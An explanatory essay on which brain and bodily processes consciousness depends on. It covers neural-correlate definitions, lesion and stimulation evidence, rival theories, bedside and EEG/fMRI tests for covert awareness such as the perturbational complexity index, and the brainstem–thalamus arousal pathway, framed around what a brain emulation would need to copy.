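# Which brain and bodily processes subjective experience needs, and what an emulation would have to copy

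## What it would take to show that a process is necessary

A being has subjective experience, or is conscious, when there is something it is like to be in the state it is in, such as feeling pain or seeing red. People are conscious when they are awake and when they dream. As far as anyone can tell, they are not conscious in coma, in the deepest sleep or under deep general anaesthesia. People have long wanted to know what in the body consciousness depends on. *Consciousness science* (Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth, 2025), a review of the field, quotes a 1902 article in which Minot urged readers of the journal *Science* to take up consciousness "as a strictly biological problem".

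Doctors and neuroscientists know several conditions that human consciousness depends on. Severe damage to the upper brainstem usually causes a coma. People pass out within seconds when their brain loses its blood supply, and a large enough dose of a general anaesthetic also makes them unconscious. But nobody has shown which process produces experience. Researchers have proposed candidates ranging from signals that spread across the whole brain to events inside single neurons. This uncertainty matters to doctors who treat unresponsive patients, and it would matter to anyone building a brain emulation (a computer model that reproduces a brain's internal workings), who would have to decide what to copy.

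Much of this work mixes up the level of consciousness, meaning whether and how fully someone is conscious, with its content, meaning what they are conscious of. Looking from an apple to a lemon changes the content but not the level, whereas dozing off changes the level. A process can be necessary for some content without being necessary for consciousness as such. For example, people who lose colour vision after a stroke no longer see red, but they are as awake as before and still see the apple in grey.

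### The parts of the brain in question

Neurons, the brain's signalling cells, communicate mainly through brief electrical pulses called spikes. Most of the argument about consciousness concerns neurons in four places.

The brainstem connects the spinal cord to the rest of the brain. It controls breathing, and groups of cells in its upper part send signals that keep the regions above them excitable. The thalamus, a pair of egg-shaped masses just above the brainstem, relays signals from the eyes, ears and skin to the cortex and receives many signals back. The cerebral cortex is the folded sheet, a few millimetres thick, that covers most of the brain. Its front portion, the prefrontal cortex, plays a large part in planning and control, while the areas for seeing, hearing and touch lie further back. The cerebellum sits below the back of the cortex and helps to coordinate movement. It has about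 four times as many neurons as the cortex, yet people with a damaged cerebellum remain conscious, so a large number of neurons is evidently not enough for consciousness.

### What a neural correlate is

The modern search for the basis of experience is called the search for the neural correlates of consciousness (NCCs). Crick and Koch (1990) gave it much of its momentum with *Towards a neurobiological theory of consciousness*. They observed that at any moment some active processes in the brain correlate with consciousness and others do not, and asked how the two differ. They wanted to know where the relevant neurons are, whether they are of a particular type, and what is special about their connections or firing. They declined to define consciousness formally because they thought an early definition would be misleading or restrictive.

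Most later researchers adopted the definition of a neural correlate of consciousness (NCC) that the philosopher David Chalmers gave in *What is a Neural Correlate of Consciousness?* (2000). A neural system N is an NCC if a given state of N is sufficient, under certain conditions C, for the corresponding state of consciousness, and no smaller part of N would suffice. Without the second requirement, the whole brain would count as the correlate of every experience, since the total state of a person's brain surely suffices for whatever that person is feeling. Neuroscientists use much the same wording. Klein, Hohwy and Bayne (2020), in *Explanation in the science of consciousness*, take as representative the phrase "the minimum neuronal mechanisms jointly sufficient for any one specific conscious percept".

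Chalmers deliberately left the word "necessary" out of his definition of a neural correlate of consciousness. Suppose that two brain systems, M and N, can each support pain and are not always active together. Both would count as correlates, but neither would be necessary, because a person could be in pain while either one was inactive. Owen and Guta (2019), in *Physically Sufficient Neural Mechanisms of Consciousness*, describe a similar case in which someone sees faces by means of one coalition of neurons, loses that coalition, and later sees faces by means of another. They argue that whether this ever happens is a matter for experiment, and that a definition requiring necessity would rule it out in advance. Fink (2016), who criticizes the accepted definition on other grounds, also says that it treats correlates as minimally sufficient "but not necessary".

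So finding an NCC does not show that experience needs it. An NCC is sufficient only under "conditions C", which Chalmers takes to be a normally functioning brain, allowing for unusual sights and sounds and limited electrical or magnetic stimulation, but not injury. Almost nobody believes that a piece of visual cortex, cut out and kept active in a jar, would still produce visual experience. Chalmers therefore separates the core NCC, which is what researchers usually mean by the term, from the total NCC, which includes every physical process the conscious state requires. Most experiments look for the core NCC, but rebuilding the capacity for experience from scratch would take the total NCC, or a substitute for each part of it.

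In a typical experiment, volunteers lie in a scanner and look at faces and then at houses, and the experimenter subtracts one pattern of brain activity from the other. This leaves activity specific to faces, much of it in a patch of cortex called the fusiform face area. Klein and colleagues point out that the subtraction also removes anything the brain needs for both tasks, so the method cannot detect processes that are necessary for all experience. They say it can show only that activity in the face area is enough for seeing a face in someone who is already awake and conscious and has the rest of a brain.

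Their remedy is to stop searching for minimally sufficient systems and look for difference-makers. A neural variable R is a difference-maker for an experience E if some intervention on R would change E. Geneticists already think this way. When they label a stretch of fruit-fly DNA with an eye colour, they mean that a change there alters the colour, given the rest of the genome, not that the DNA could produce a coloured eye by itself. I think most experiments on consciousness identify difference-makers. This is a weaker result than necessity, because a variable can alter an experience that would have continued in some form without it.

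### Enabling conditions, constitutive processes and after-effects

Suppose a man stubs his toe. If his heart stopped pumping blood to his brain, he would soon feel nothing. His heartbeat is an enabling condition, which must be in place for the pain to occur but is not part of what produces it. The constitutive process is the activity in his nervous system that the pain consists in or directly arises from, and nobody has identified it. When he then swears and remembers to move the chair, these are after-effects of the pain.

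The signals that travel up his leg don't belong to any of these groups. They help cause the pain, but people who have lost a leg can feel pain in the missing foot, so the pain cannot consist of those signals.

All of these correlate with pain, so a correlation alone is weak evidence that pain needs any one of them. After-effects are a particular problem in laboratory experiments. When a volunteer presses a button to report a face, some of their brain activity comes from seeing the face, and some comes from holding it in mind, choosing a response and moving a finger. Some experimenters now let people watch without reporting, and infer what they see from eye movements or changes in pupil size.

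Enabling conditions raise a more philosophical difficulty. Crick and Koch thought it misleading to say that consciousness depends on the brainstem's arousal system, and compared this to believing that the characteristic part of a television set is its power supply. The comparison is persuasive if the brainstem only keeps the cortex running. But Klein and colleagues point out that "enabling" can mean two things. An enabling condition might only help switch on the core process, which would produce experience however it was activated. Or it might work together with the core process to produce experience, as oxygen works together with the striking of a match to produce fire. Oxygen is as important to the fire as the match, even though people who explain a fire usually mention the match. On this second reading, which factor researchers call the core and which they call the background depends on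 what they want to explain.

Experiments cannot easily distinguish these readings. *Closing in on the constitution of consciousness* treats separating constituents from mere correlates as a problem that science has to face, but allows that later work may show the distinction to be misguided. The distinction still matters in practice. If blood only supplies oxygen and fuel, something else could supply them. But if a process is part of what experience consists in, a substitute that only keeps the neighbouring neurons going might leave out the experience.

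### Necessary for whom?

The statement that experience needs some process P can mean at least three things, and people often slide from one to another.

The weakest claim is that a process P is necessary in an intact adult human, meaning that if P were removed from a healthy adult and nothing else changed, experience would stop. A stronger claim is that P is necessary in any mammal brain, including those of infants, other species, and people whose brains developed unusually or reorganised after an injury. The strongest claim is that P is necessary in any system, including ones that did not evolve.

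Whether a heart is necessary for consciousness depends on which systems the claim covers. An intact adult needs a beating heart to stay conscious. But patients with a total artificial heart sit up and talk, so a mammal brain needs a supply of oxygenated blood, not a heart made of muscle. Operations on patients cannot show whether every conscious system needs something like blood, or a metabolism at all.

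Nearly all the evidence bears on the first claim. Animal experiments and rare clinical cases extend some of it to the second. The third requires an argument about what kind of thing consciousness is. On that question, functionalists hold that the right causal organisation is enough in any material, while biological naturalists hold that consciousness depends on biological properties a computer simulation would lack.

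Chalmers's definition has a similar restriction. He calls a neural state sufficient if it is sufficient given the laws of nature, and he leaves open whether the same state without experience is conceivable. Owen and Guta reach a compatible view by considering the alternative. If a brain state were logically sufficient for pain, as being a bachelor is sufficient for being unmarried, a researcher could work out from the definition alone which brain states are painful. Nobody can do that, so researchers have to look at brains and ask people what they feel, and the regularities they find are regularities about the brains they looked at.

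### Recording, loss, stimulation and replacement

Recording brain activity shows which activity accompanies an experience, but not whether the experience depends on it. Chalmers's favourite example comes from Nikos Logothetis and colleagues, who trained monkeys to press one bar for a horizontal grating and another for a vertical one, then showed a different grating to each eye. People in this situation see one image for a while and then the other, though the images don't change, and the monkeys' bar presses suggested that they did too. Most cells in the primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, kept responding to what was in front of the eyes. In the inferior temporal cortex, further along the pathway, almost all the relevant cells responded according to which grating the monkey indicated it saw. This is evidence against most cells in the primary visual cortex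 being the correlate of seeing a grating. It does not show that the monkey needed its inferior temporal cortex to see one, because cells there might have been receiving the outcome of a process elsewhere.

Evidence from loss comes closer to showing that a process is necessary. If a stroke, an operation or a drug removes a process and experience ends, then the person needed that process or something else that the same event removed. Loss alone does not show whether the process was constitutive or enabling, so it cannot distinguish the role of the heart from that of the cortex. The inference also assumes that experience has ended, but an unresponsive patient may still be conscious.

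The opposite result is more decisive. One clear case of a conscious person who lacks P refutes the claim that every human needs P, although P could still contribute to experience in everyone else. In the earlier example, M and N can each support pain. A surgeon who destroyed M would find that the patient still felt pain, and a surgeon who destroyed N in a different patient would find the same. Both might wrongly conclude that the region they destroyed had nothing to do with pain.

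Recovery can similarly hide a region's contribution. After a year of adapting, a brain may use one region for what another used to do, so examining a patient long after surgery shows what the reorganised brain needs. Blocking a region briefly and reversibly, with a drug or a magnetic pulse, leaves less time for adaptation, so it is a better guide to what the intact brain needs.

Chalmers calls lesion studies "methodologically dangerous" because an injury changes the brain's architecture, and a system may support experience only within a given architecture. Suppose N is a true correlate, and that it supports experience through its effects on other regions. A cut just downstream of N would abolish the experience but leave N active. An investigator who saw N active in an unconscious patient might then rule it out, and could rule out almost any candidate by the same reasoning. Chalmers accepts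 lesions as indirect evidence, to be weighed case by case. That seems right to me for questions about where the correlate lies, but people who have survived without P are still the best evidence on whether a human can be conscious without it.

Stimulation means activating neurons artificially. When a surgeon applies current to a region of cortex and the patient reports a face that is not there, activity in that region is enough to start the experience, given the rest of the brain. Chalmers describes how stimulation can also test whether a region is necessary. The experimenter stimulates the area just after the candidate region in the pathway. If the person has the experience while the candidate stays quiet, the experience did not need the candidate. The test works only where few connections run backwards, since otherwise the stimulation will also activate the candidate, and the cortex has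 many backward connections. Very strong stimulation can also put large areas out of action, which amounts to a lesion.

Replacement is the rarest kind of evidence and the only kind that directly shows what a substitute could do. A cochlear implant sends electrical pulses to the auditory nerve in place of the damaged sensory cells of the inner ear, and people with these implants can hear. The experience of hearing therefore does not require those cells, as long as something else delivers signals to the nerve. In a 1983 passage quoted by Noë and Thompson (2004), Davida Teller and Edward Pugh reasoned the same way about sight. They called the neurons whose activity is necessary for a given visual experience the "bridge locus". They argued that these neurons could not be in the retina, because someone without a retina would presumably still see if one could stimulate the neurons properly.

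Nobody has yet replaced a working region of human cortex with an artificial equivalent. Such an operation would also be hard to interpret. If the new part did everything the old part did for the rest of the brain, the patient would say that nothing had changed, whether or not the experience had survived.

### What the main theories require

No single experiment isolates the constitutive process, so much depends on theory. *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness* (2025) is the fullest recent comparison of theories. In it, Mudrik, Boly and colleagues write up and extend a 2022 public debate between proponents of rival theories.

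Stanislas Dehaene defended global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT), which holds that a content becomes conscious when neurons with long-range connections, mainly in prefrontal and parietal cortex, suddenly amplify it and broadcast it across the brain. Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory requires only that signals pass back from higher to lower sensory areas, so a loop within the visual cortex may be enough for seeing, without attention or report. Stephen Fleming defended higher-order theories, which hold that the brain must also represent, in some way, that it is in a given perceptual state. On these theories, a representation of an apple can guide the hand to the apple without any experience of it. Melanie Boly presented integrated information theory (IIT), which identifies experience with the integrated cause-and-effect structure of a physical system. Its proponents place that structure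 mainly in the back half of the cortex in humans, and they think experience depends on the structure rather than on any computation or function.

In Anil Seth's account of predictive processing, the brain constantly guesses at the causes of its sensory signals, including signals from inside the body, and the content of experience is its current best guess. Seth grants that this account does not yet give necessary and sufficient conditions for consciousness. He also raises the possibility that only living systems can be conscious, but says this can't be tested for now.

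All five theories look chiefly to the cortex. Others, which had no speaker in the debate, place the essential work below it.

The participants agreed on what they want to explain: why there is experience at all, and why a particular experience feels as it does. They agreed on little else. For example, people absorbed in a task often fail to notice something in plain view, an effect called inattentional blindness. The participants accept the data but disagree about whether people see the thing without registering it or don't see it. Lamme holds that they consciously see it. Boly thinks they may experience some simple features, such as patches of colour or edges, without experiencing what kind of object it is. Dehaene and Fleming say people have no experience of it. Lamme remarked that the choice had come to resemble a difference of taste, and the group could not agree on how to justify any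 criterion for calling a state conscious.

To show that experience needs attention, a researcher must find that experience is absent whenever attention is absent. Theorists disagree about whether experience is absent in the standard case.

The theories also differ in which aspect of consciousness their experiments study. Mudrik and colleagues drew on a database of 503 experiments. Of those that concern recurrent processing theory, 97% deal with the content of consciousness, as do 72% for GNWT and 71% for higher-order theories. For IIT, 81% deal with whether someone is conscious at all. Two theories can thus each have many supporting results but few that address the same question. Even the joint trial that compared GNWT with IIT tested claims about where and when the brain is active, and did not measure integrated information itself.

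Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth say that consciousness research has reached an "uneasy stasis". They cite a recent survey that counted more than 200 approaches to explaining consciousness. They also cite an analysis of experiments on the leading theories, which found that only 15% of the experiments challenged a theory, 35% were designed to test a theory's predictions, and 7% tested more than one theory. We would expect figures like these if researchers mostly look for their favoured process in conscious people and find it there. Looking for conscious people who lack the process would be a better test of whether it is necessary.

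Some theorists have said what finding would count against their theories. Lamme says that experience without any recurrent signalling would seriously undermine his, though he no longer requires feedback to reach all the way back to the primary visual cortex. His theory also has yet to specify which recurrent loops count, since the spinal cord is full of them and few people think it is conscious. Fleming would want to switch off the neural basis of the higher-order representation and test whether people still claimed to be aware of what it represents. If they did, he would have to reformulate his theory. Nobody can run this experiment yet, partly because the theory does not specify which part of the brain to switch off.

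## How experience is detected in people who cannot report it

To say that an injury ended someone's experience, a neurologist has to know which part of the brain it destroyed and that the patient no longer feels anything. A scan can show the damage, but no instrument measures experience directly, so the neurologist needs an indirect test for the loss of feeling. Researchers have calibrated most of these tests on people who could report whether they were conscious, either at the time or after waking up, and then used them on people who cannot.

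*Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum* (2026), a review of the anaesthetic ketamine, distinguishes responsiveness (a visible reaction), connectedness (experience of the surroundings) and consciousness (experience of any kind). These usually occur together, but in people who cannot report their experience, some can be present without the others. A dreamer is conscious but neither connected nor responsive. A patient who is awake but completely paralysed is conscious and connected but not responsive.

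### Behaviour at the bedside

People who survive a severe brain injury often begin in a coma, with no sign of wakefulness or awareness. Some then enter a vegetative state, also called unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, in which they are awake at times but move only by reflex. Patients in a minimally conscious state show signs of awareness that come and go, such as following an object with their eyes.

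Doctors tell these states apart mainly with the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised, which scores a patient's responses to sounds, sights, touch and spoken commands on 23 items. The scale improves on informal observation. *Different diseases, same circuits* (Toker and Monti, 2025) cites estimates that doctors who use no sensitive standardised scale misdiagnose as many as 40% of cases. But the scale measures only behaviour. A patient who does not squeeze a hand on request may be unconscious, or may be deaf, unable to understand speech or unable to control the hand. Doctors sometimes diagnose a vegetative state in people with locked-in syndrome, who are fully aware but almost completely paralysed.

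### Following commands without moving

A patient who cannot move may still be able to imagine moving. *Uncovering Consciousness in Unresponsive ICU Patients* (2019) describes the best-known test of this kind. The patient lies in a functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scanner, which tracks changes in blood oxygen across the brain, and the examiner asks them to imagine playing tennis and then visiting their home. Healthy volunteers show a different pattern of brain activity for each task. If the patient shows the same pattern as the volunteers for each task, they have apparently heard the words, understood them and chosen to comply. Other versions use electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. A brain response to hearing speech is not enough, because some patients' brains process language without any further sign of consciousness.

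Patients have cognitive motor dissociation when they follow commands on fMRI or EEG but not at the bedside. It is the best-documented form of covert consciousness. An early large study found it in about 10% of vegetative patients. *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) pooled results from 353 adults at six centres. Of the 241 who did not follow commands at the bedside, 60 (25%) followed them on fMRI or EEG.

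Among the 140 patients in a coma or vegetative state, 28, or one in five, followed commands on fMRI or EEG. Some later papers, including *Can she hear me?* (2026), give the figure for patients in a vegetative state as one in four, but that is the rate among all 241 patients. The other 101 were minimally conscious, so their doctors already thought they had some awareness.

These tests also miss many conscious people. In the same study, another 112 patients followed commands or spoke intelligibly at the bedside, but only 43 of them (38%) had a positive result on fMRI or EEG. Even in healthy volunteers, the centres' earlier rates of positive results ranged from 70% to 100%. Bodien and colleagues suggest that keeping up a mental task for several minutes takes more memory and attention than squeezing a hand once, and they note that the centres set strict statistical thresholds to avoid false positives.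 Detection rates were also higher when patients had both tests. Among patients who did not respond at the bedside, the rate was 46% with both fMRI and EEG, 18% with fMRI alone and 13% with EEG alone. It ranged from 2% to 45% across centres, which had recruited different kinds of patients and used different tasks.

A positive result is therefore strong evidence that someone is conscious, while a negative result is hardly evidence at all that they are not.

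### A hand left free during surgery

Surgical patients often receive a muscle relaxant along with the anaesthetic, so they could not move even if they were awake. In the isolated forearm technique, the anaesthetist inflates a cuff around one arm before giving the relaxant, which keeps the drug out of that forearm. The patient can still move that hand, and the anaesthetist asks them to squeeze.

*Isolated forearm technique* (Linassi, Zanatta and colleagues, 2018) combined 22 studies, in which 393 of 1,131 patients (34.8%) responded at some point. That figure is probably too high for ordinary surgery today, because the studies were mostly small and of low quality, and the reviewers judged 16 of the 34 drug regimens inadequate. The largest of the 22, *Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation* (Sanders, Gaskell and colleagues, 2017), tested 260 patients during routine care,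 just after the anaesthetist had inserted a breathing tube. Twelve (4.6%) responded, and five of them squeezed a second time to signal pain. Lennertz, Pryor and colleagues repeated the test in patients aged 18 to 40, and 37 of 338 (11%) responded. They also read out nonsense statements as a control. Thirteen patients responded only to the command and four only to the nonsense, so a few of the movements were probably not replies.

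*Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness* (Pandit, 2025) describes a more basic problem with the technique. These patients squeeze when asked, but they hardly ever move to attract attention, as a person who woke up during an operation presumably would. Under similarly light anaesthesia, patients who receive no muscle relaxant may jerk or grimace when the surgeon cuts, but in two studies with 300 patients in all, none moved on command. Pandit suggests that partial paralysis itself arouses the brain, and he does not treat the squeeze as a sign of consciousness. If he is right about arousal, the technique may produce some of the awareness that it detects. However, it is hard to see how someone could answer a question about pain by reflex.

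Many anaesthetists rely instead on the bispectral index, a number computed from EEG over the forehead, and usually aim for a value between 40 and 60 during surgery. Patients have squeezed a hand on command while their index was in that range. The index also fell as low as 44 in wide-awake volunteers whom researchers had given a muscle relaxant but no anaesthetic. One likely reason is that part of the signal normally comes from muscles in the scalp and face. The index can fail badly in someone who is awake and paralysed, though it works tolerably well in the people it was designed for.

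### Asking people after they wake up

Sleep researchers wake people and ask what was just going through their minds. *Foundations of Human Consciousness* (2021) reports two experiments that used this method on healthy men, one with 39 under anaesthetic drugs and one with 37 in non-REM sleep, which includes deep sleep. The researchers woke the men abruptly from an unresponsive state and interviewed them at once, and most described some experience. In a later experiment, reported in *Decreased Thalamic Activity Is a Correlate for Disconnectedness during Anesthesia* (2023), the proportion who described an experience ranged from 4 of 11 people to 15 of 18, depending on the drug.

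These interviews show that people who do not respond are often conscious. They are much less useful for showing that someone was unconscious, because a person who reports nothing may have forgotten. In the study by Sanders and colleagues, none of the 253 patients who answered questions after surgery remembered the operation, although a dozen patients in the study had squeezed a hand on request during it. People may also make up a dream as they wake. Colombo, Napolitani and colleagues (2019), in *The spectral exponent of the resting EEG indexes the presence of consciousness*, acknowledge both risks and call such reports "the only available option" for assessing consciousness beyond responsiveness.

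### The perturbational complexity index

Like the bispectral index, but unlike the other tests described so far, the perturbational complexity index (PCI) does not require people to do anything, either at the time or afterwards. *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior* (Casali, Gosseries and colleagues, 2013) starts from the idea that consciousness needs a brain whose parts affect one another (integration) but don't all do the same thing (differentiation). To measure both, researchers briefly stimulate the cortex and record how complex its response is.

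1. A coil against the scalp delivers a brief magnetic pulse, which activates the cortex underneath.
2. Sixty electrodes record the EEG for the next 300 milliseconds. The researchers repeat the pulse many times, typically 150 or so, and average the recordings to remove activity unrelated to the pulse.
3. From this average they estimate how much current each small patch of cortex produced at each moment. They write 1 if the pulse caused a statistically significant response and 0 if it did not. This gives a grid with a row for each patch and a column for each moment.
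4. They compress the grid with a Lempel-Ziv algorithm, a relative of those that make zip files. It counts how many different patterns of 1s and 0s it needs to describe the whole grid.
5. A nearly empty grid compresses well just because it is nearly empty. To correct for this, they divide the count by roughly what a random grid of the same size, with the same share of 1s, would give.

If c is the number of patterns, L the number of entries in the grid and p the share of 1s, then

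PCI = c · log₂L / (L · H), where H = −p·log₂p − (1−p)·log₂(1−p).

One volunteer's results show why the index must measure both integration and differentiation. While the volunteer was awake, the pulse set off a varied chain of responses in many areas, and PCI was 0.51. In non-REM sleep, the same pulse produced a brief response near the coil, and PCI was 0.21. A much stronger pulse during sleep activated most of the cortex, but nearly all of it responded the same way. The grid was full but repetitive, so it compressed well, and PCI was only 0.23.

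PCI ranged from 0.44 to 0.67 in 32 healthy people while they were awake, and from 0.12 to 0.31 in those also tested in non-REM sleep or under anaesthetics that abolish consciousness.

Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues then looked for a cutoff in 150 people who could confirm whether they had been conscious, some of them healthy and some with brain injuries (*Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, 2016). A cutoff of 0.31 separated the conscious from the unconscious states without error. Because they chose the cutoff to fit this sample, the results in new patients are more informative. Of 38 minimally conscious patients, 36 scored above the cutoff. Of 43 vegetative patients, 9 scored above it, 21 scored below it, and 13 had no measurable response to the pulse.

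In *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, a Moscow team (Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues, 2020) applied the same cutoff to its own patients. Eleven of 12 minimally conscious patients scored above it, as did 4 of 11 vegetative patients. The researchers who analysed the recordings did not know the diagnoses. Six months later, one of the four high-scoring vegetative patients had become minimally conscious, two had not improved, and the team had no news of the fourth.

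Nobody knows whether the high-scoring vegetative patients were conscious during the test. Casarotto and colleagues say only that such patients may retain a capacity for consciousness. A low score is also hard to interpret, because a pulse aimed at damaged cortex produces no response. For this reason, Sinitsyn and colleagues used each patient's highest score from any site, but they could test only one site in half of their patients, so they may have underestimated some scores. The method also requires specialised equipment and hours of work. *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG* (2026) describes a quicker version that needs fewer electrodes and has a sensitivity of 91.9%.

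### The spectral exponent

The EEG spectral exponent is simpler to obtain because it needs only a few minutes of ordinary EEG and no stimulation pulse. Slow fluctuations in the EEG are stronger than fast ones, and power falls with frequency f roughly as 1/f^α. On logarithmic axes, this is a straight line with slope −α, which is the spectral exponent. The line usually becomes steeper when people lose consciousness, because slow activity makes up a larger share of the total power.

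Colombo and colleagues tested the exponent on 15 volunteers, each made unresponsive with one of three anaesthetics. It separated the five who later described vivid dreams from the ten who reported nothing, and it correlated strongly with PCI. *The role of etiology in the identification of clinical markers of consciousness* (Maschke, Belloli and colleagues, 2024) analysed EEG from 260 patients. The exponent helped to distinguish diagnoses when the injury came from a blow or a stroke, but not when it came from lack of oxygen.

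### How errors distort the map

Suppose that 25 of 100 unresponsive patients are conscious, and that a test gives a positive result for 75% of conscious patients and, wrongly, for 5% of unconscious ones. Doctors using it would identify about 19 of the 25 conscious patients, miss about 6, and wrongly label about 4 of the 75 unconscious patients as conscious. These numbers are invented. Bodien and colleagues found a detection rate of only 38% in patients who visibly followed commands, and at that rate the doctors would identify about 10 of the 25.

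Suppose that researchers use these labels to work out which brain regions consciousness needs. The test relies on spoken commands, and the six patients whom the doctors missed have all lost a region that people use to understand speech. Almost everyone without that region will be labeled "unconscious", so the researchers will conclude that consciousness needs it, when patients only need it to pass the test. A larger sample won't help, because the test will still miss the same kind of patient.

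The four false positives cause the opposite mistake. Suppose consciousness does need a certain part of the thalamus, and one of these four patients has lost it. That patient will look like a conscious person without the region, and a single clear case like this is enough to refute the claim that the region is necessary. So a surprising case should rest on more than one positive test.

### The circularity objection

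Researchers classified the people in their validation samples as conscious or unconscious based on what they reported. If a marker tracked something that accompanies experience in those people, such as the ability to form a memory of it, the marker would pass every validation. It could still fail in a patient who has experiences and immediately forgets them, and testing more people who can report would not reveal the problem.

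Maschke and colleagues warn that validating a marker against bedside behaviour may yield markers of responsiveness instead of consciousness. This concern partly applies to PCI's 94.7% sensitivity in minimally conscious patients, because they are diagnosed by their behaviour. PCI is also based on integrated information theory, whose originator, Giulio Tononi, helped invent the measure. Using a low PCI to show that a patient has lost consciousness, and then citing that patient as evidence that consciousness needs integration, is therefore partly circular.

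The usual reply is that several markers with different weaknesses can support one another. Early thermometer makers had no perfect thermometer to check theirs against, but they made progress by comparing instruments. PCI has passed a demanding check against later reports. It is high in people who are unresponsive while dreaming or under ketamine but later describe experiences, so it does not simply measure responsiveness. One of the vegetative patients in Moscow had a high PCI and a nearly normal resting EEG, and later became minimally conscious. Each fact is weak evidence that the patient was already conscious, but together they are stronger evidence.

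Researchers have also rejected markers by comparing them with other evidence. *Illuminating consciousness* (2026) gives two examples. Fast, synchronised brain activity called gamma can persist under anaesthesia and in dreamless sleep, and an electrical brain wave called the P300 sometimes appears in comatose patients. Even in these cases, researchers assumed that the people concerned were not conscious.

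The reply works only to the extent that the markers are independent. PCI and the spectral exponent both come from EEG, and researchers have checked both against what people remember after waking, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem. fMRI and EEG tests of command-following are more independent, but Bodien and colleagues found that the two agreed barely more often than chance. Patients' awareness may have fluctuated between sessions, or the two methods may measure different things.

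Convergent results are most convincing when a patient's brain resembles those in the validation sample, and least convincing for tissue that can never report. In *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025) applied the spectral exponent to cortex that surgeons had disconnected from the rest of the brain. They inferred that this cortex has little or no awareness, but they describe the inference as provisional.

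## The brainstem and thalamus

Coma is the easiest loss of consciousness for a doctor to recognise, because the patient's eyes stay closed and the patient can't be woken. It is a failure of arousal, which means wakefulness. Neurologists distinguish arousal from awareness, which means having some experience of oneself or one's surroundings. Most treat arousal as necessary for awareness, but people have experiences in dreams while asleep, so consciousness may depend more on an active cortex than on wakefulness.

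According to *A Century Searching for the Neurons Necessary for Wakefulness* (Grady, Boes and Geerling, 2022), the upper brainstem is the only place in the nervous system where a single small injury can cause coma. The cortex seems to have no such spot. *Cortical lesions causing loss of consciousness are anticorrelated with the dorsal brainstem* compared 171 patients with cortical injuries, 107 of whom had lost consciousness briefly or for longer, and found no single location associated with the loss.

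### From the brainstem to the cortex

The arousal pathway begins in the tegmentum, the core of the brainstem, where the pons meets the midbrain above it. Several clusters of neurons, called nuclei, lie there within a few millimetres of one another. Some, such as the locus coeruleus, release neuromodulators, chemicals that change how large groups of neurons respond. Others, such as the parabrachial nucleus, mainly send fast excitatory signals.

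Their fibres run upwards through the midbrain. Some go straight to the cortex, and the rest reach it through relays:

- The central thalamus includes a group of cells called the intralaminar nuclei. As *The intralaminar thalamus* describes, these receive fibres from several brainstem arousal centres and have strong two-way connections with the frontal cortex and with association areas further back.
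- The hypothalamus lies just below the thalamus, and many arousal fibres pass through it.
- The basal forebrain, at the underside of the front of the brain, sends its own fibres on to the cortex.

Cortex that has lost all this input falls into slow waves, large oscillations below about 2 Hz that also occur in deep sleep. Steady input from below keeps it in the faster, less regular activity of wakefulness. Part of this change can be seen in single cells. *Thalamus Modulates Consciousness via Layer-Specific Control of Cortex* (Redinbaugh, Phillips and colleagues, 2020) reports recordings from 845 neurons in the thalamus and the frontal and parietal cortex of two macaques. During sleep and anaesthesia, neurons in the deep layers of the cortex and in the central lateral nucleus, one of the intralaminar group, fired less than during wakefulness. Neurons in the upper and middle layers showed no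 such drop.

Frédéric Bremer found the first strong evidence for the pathway in experiments on cats. Their EEG still alternated between sleep and waking patterns after he cut between the brainstem and the spinal cord, but showed continuous slow waves after he cut through the midbrain. Later experimenters cut at different levels of the pons and found that a difference of a few millimetres determined whether the EEG was normal or comatose.

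Nobody has identified the essential cells within those few millimetres. Experimenters have silenced or destroyed the neurons that make each well-known arousal chemical, one type at a time, and the animals stayed awake for most or all of their usual hours. One group put rats into a coma by injecting a toxin around the parabrachial nucleus, but the toxin killed many kinds of neuron, and other researchers who destroyed the same nucleus to study taste or breathing reported no coma. Grady and colleagues see two likely explanations. Many cell groups may help keep the animal awake, so that it can lose any one of them, or a group that nobody has yet tested may be mainly responsible. They favour the second because the boundary is so sharp, but several groups acting together in the same small space would produce an equally sharp boundary.

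### Small injuries that cause coma

In people, the evidence comes mainly from strokes. Parvizi and Damasio (2003), in *Neuroanatomical correlates of brainstem coma*, studied nine comatose patients with damage to the tegmentum, on both sides in seven of them. In four patients the damage was limited to the pons, so an injury there can cause coma without damaging the midbrain.

*A human brain network derived from coma-causing brainstem lesions* (Fischer, Boes and colleagues, 2016) compared 12 brainstem injuries that had caused coma with 24 that had not. The comparison group was needed because the injuries of comatose patients may overlap only where brainstem strokes tend to happen. Coma was associated with damage to one small region, towards the back and side of the upper pontine tegmentum. The region was damaged in 10 of the 12 coma patients and one of the 24 others, a close but imperfect match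 (Neuroscience News, *Insight Into the ‘Seat of Human Consciousness’*).

Fischer and colleagues then used brain scans of healthy people to find which parts of the cortex rise and fall in activity together with this region. They found two, one in the insula and one in the anterior cingulate cortex. Activity in these two areas was only weakly correlated in patients with disorders of consciousness. Correlated activity cannot show which area influences which, or whether a nerve fibre joins them.

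Edlow, Olchanyi and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal MRI reveals brainstem connections that sustain wakefulness in human consciousness*, used very detailed MRI to trace bundles of fibres in the brains of three people who had died, and stained the tissue to identify the nuclei. Their map links the brainstem's arousal nuclei with one another, with the relays above them and with the default mode network, a set of cortical areas that are most active when people are at rest. Three brains are a small sample, and the scans could not resolve individual fibres, so the routes are inferences (PsyPost, *Mapping human consciousness*). Scans of living patients fit the general picture. Snider and colleagues, cited in *Multimodal MRI reveals three-tiered pathological co-alterations in prolonged disorders of consciousness*, found about 20% fewer connections from the tegmentum to the thalamus, hypothalamus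 and basal forebrain in comatose patients.

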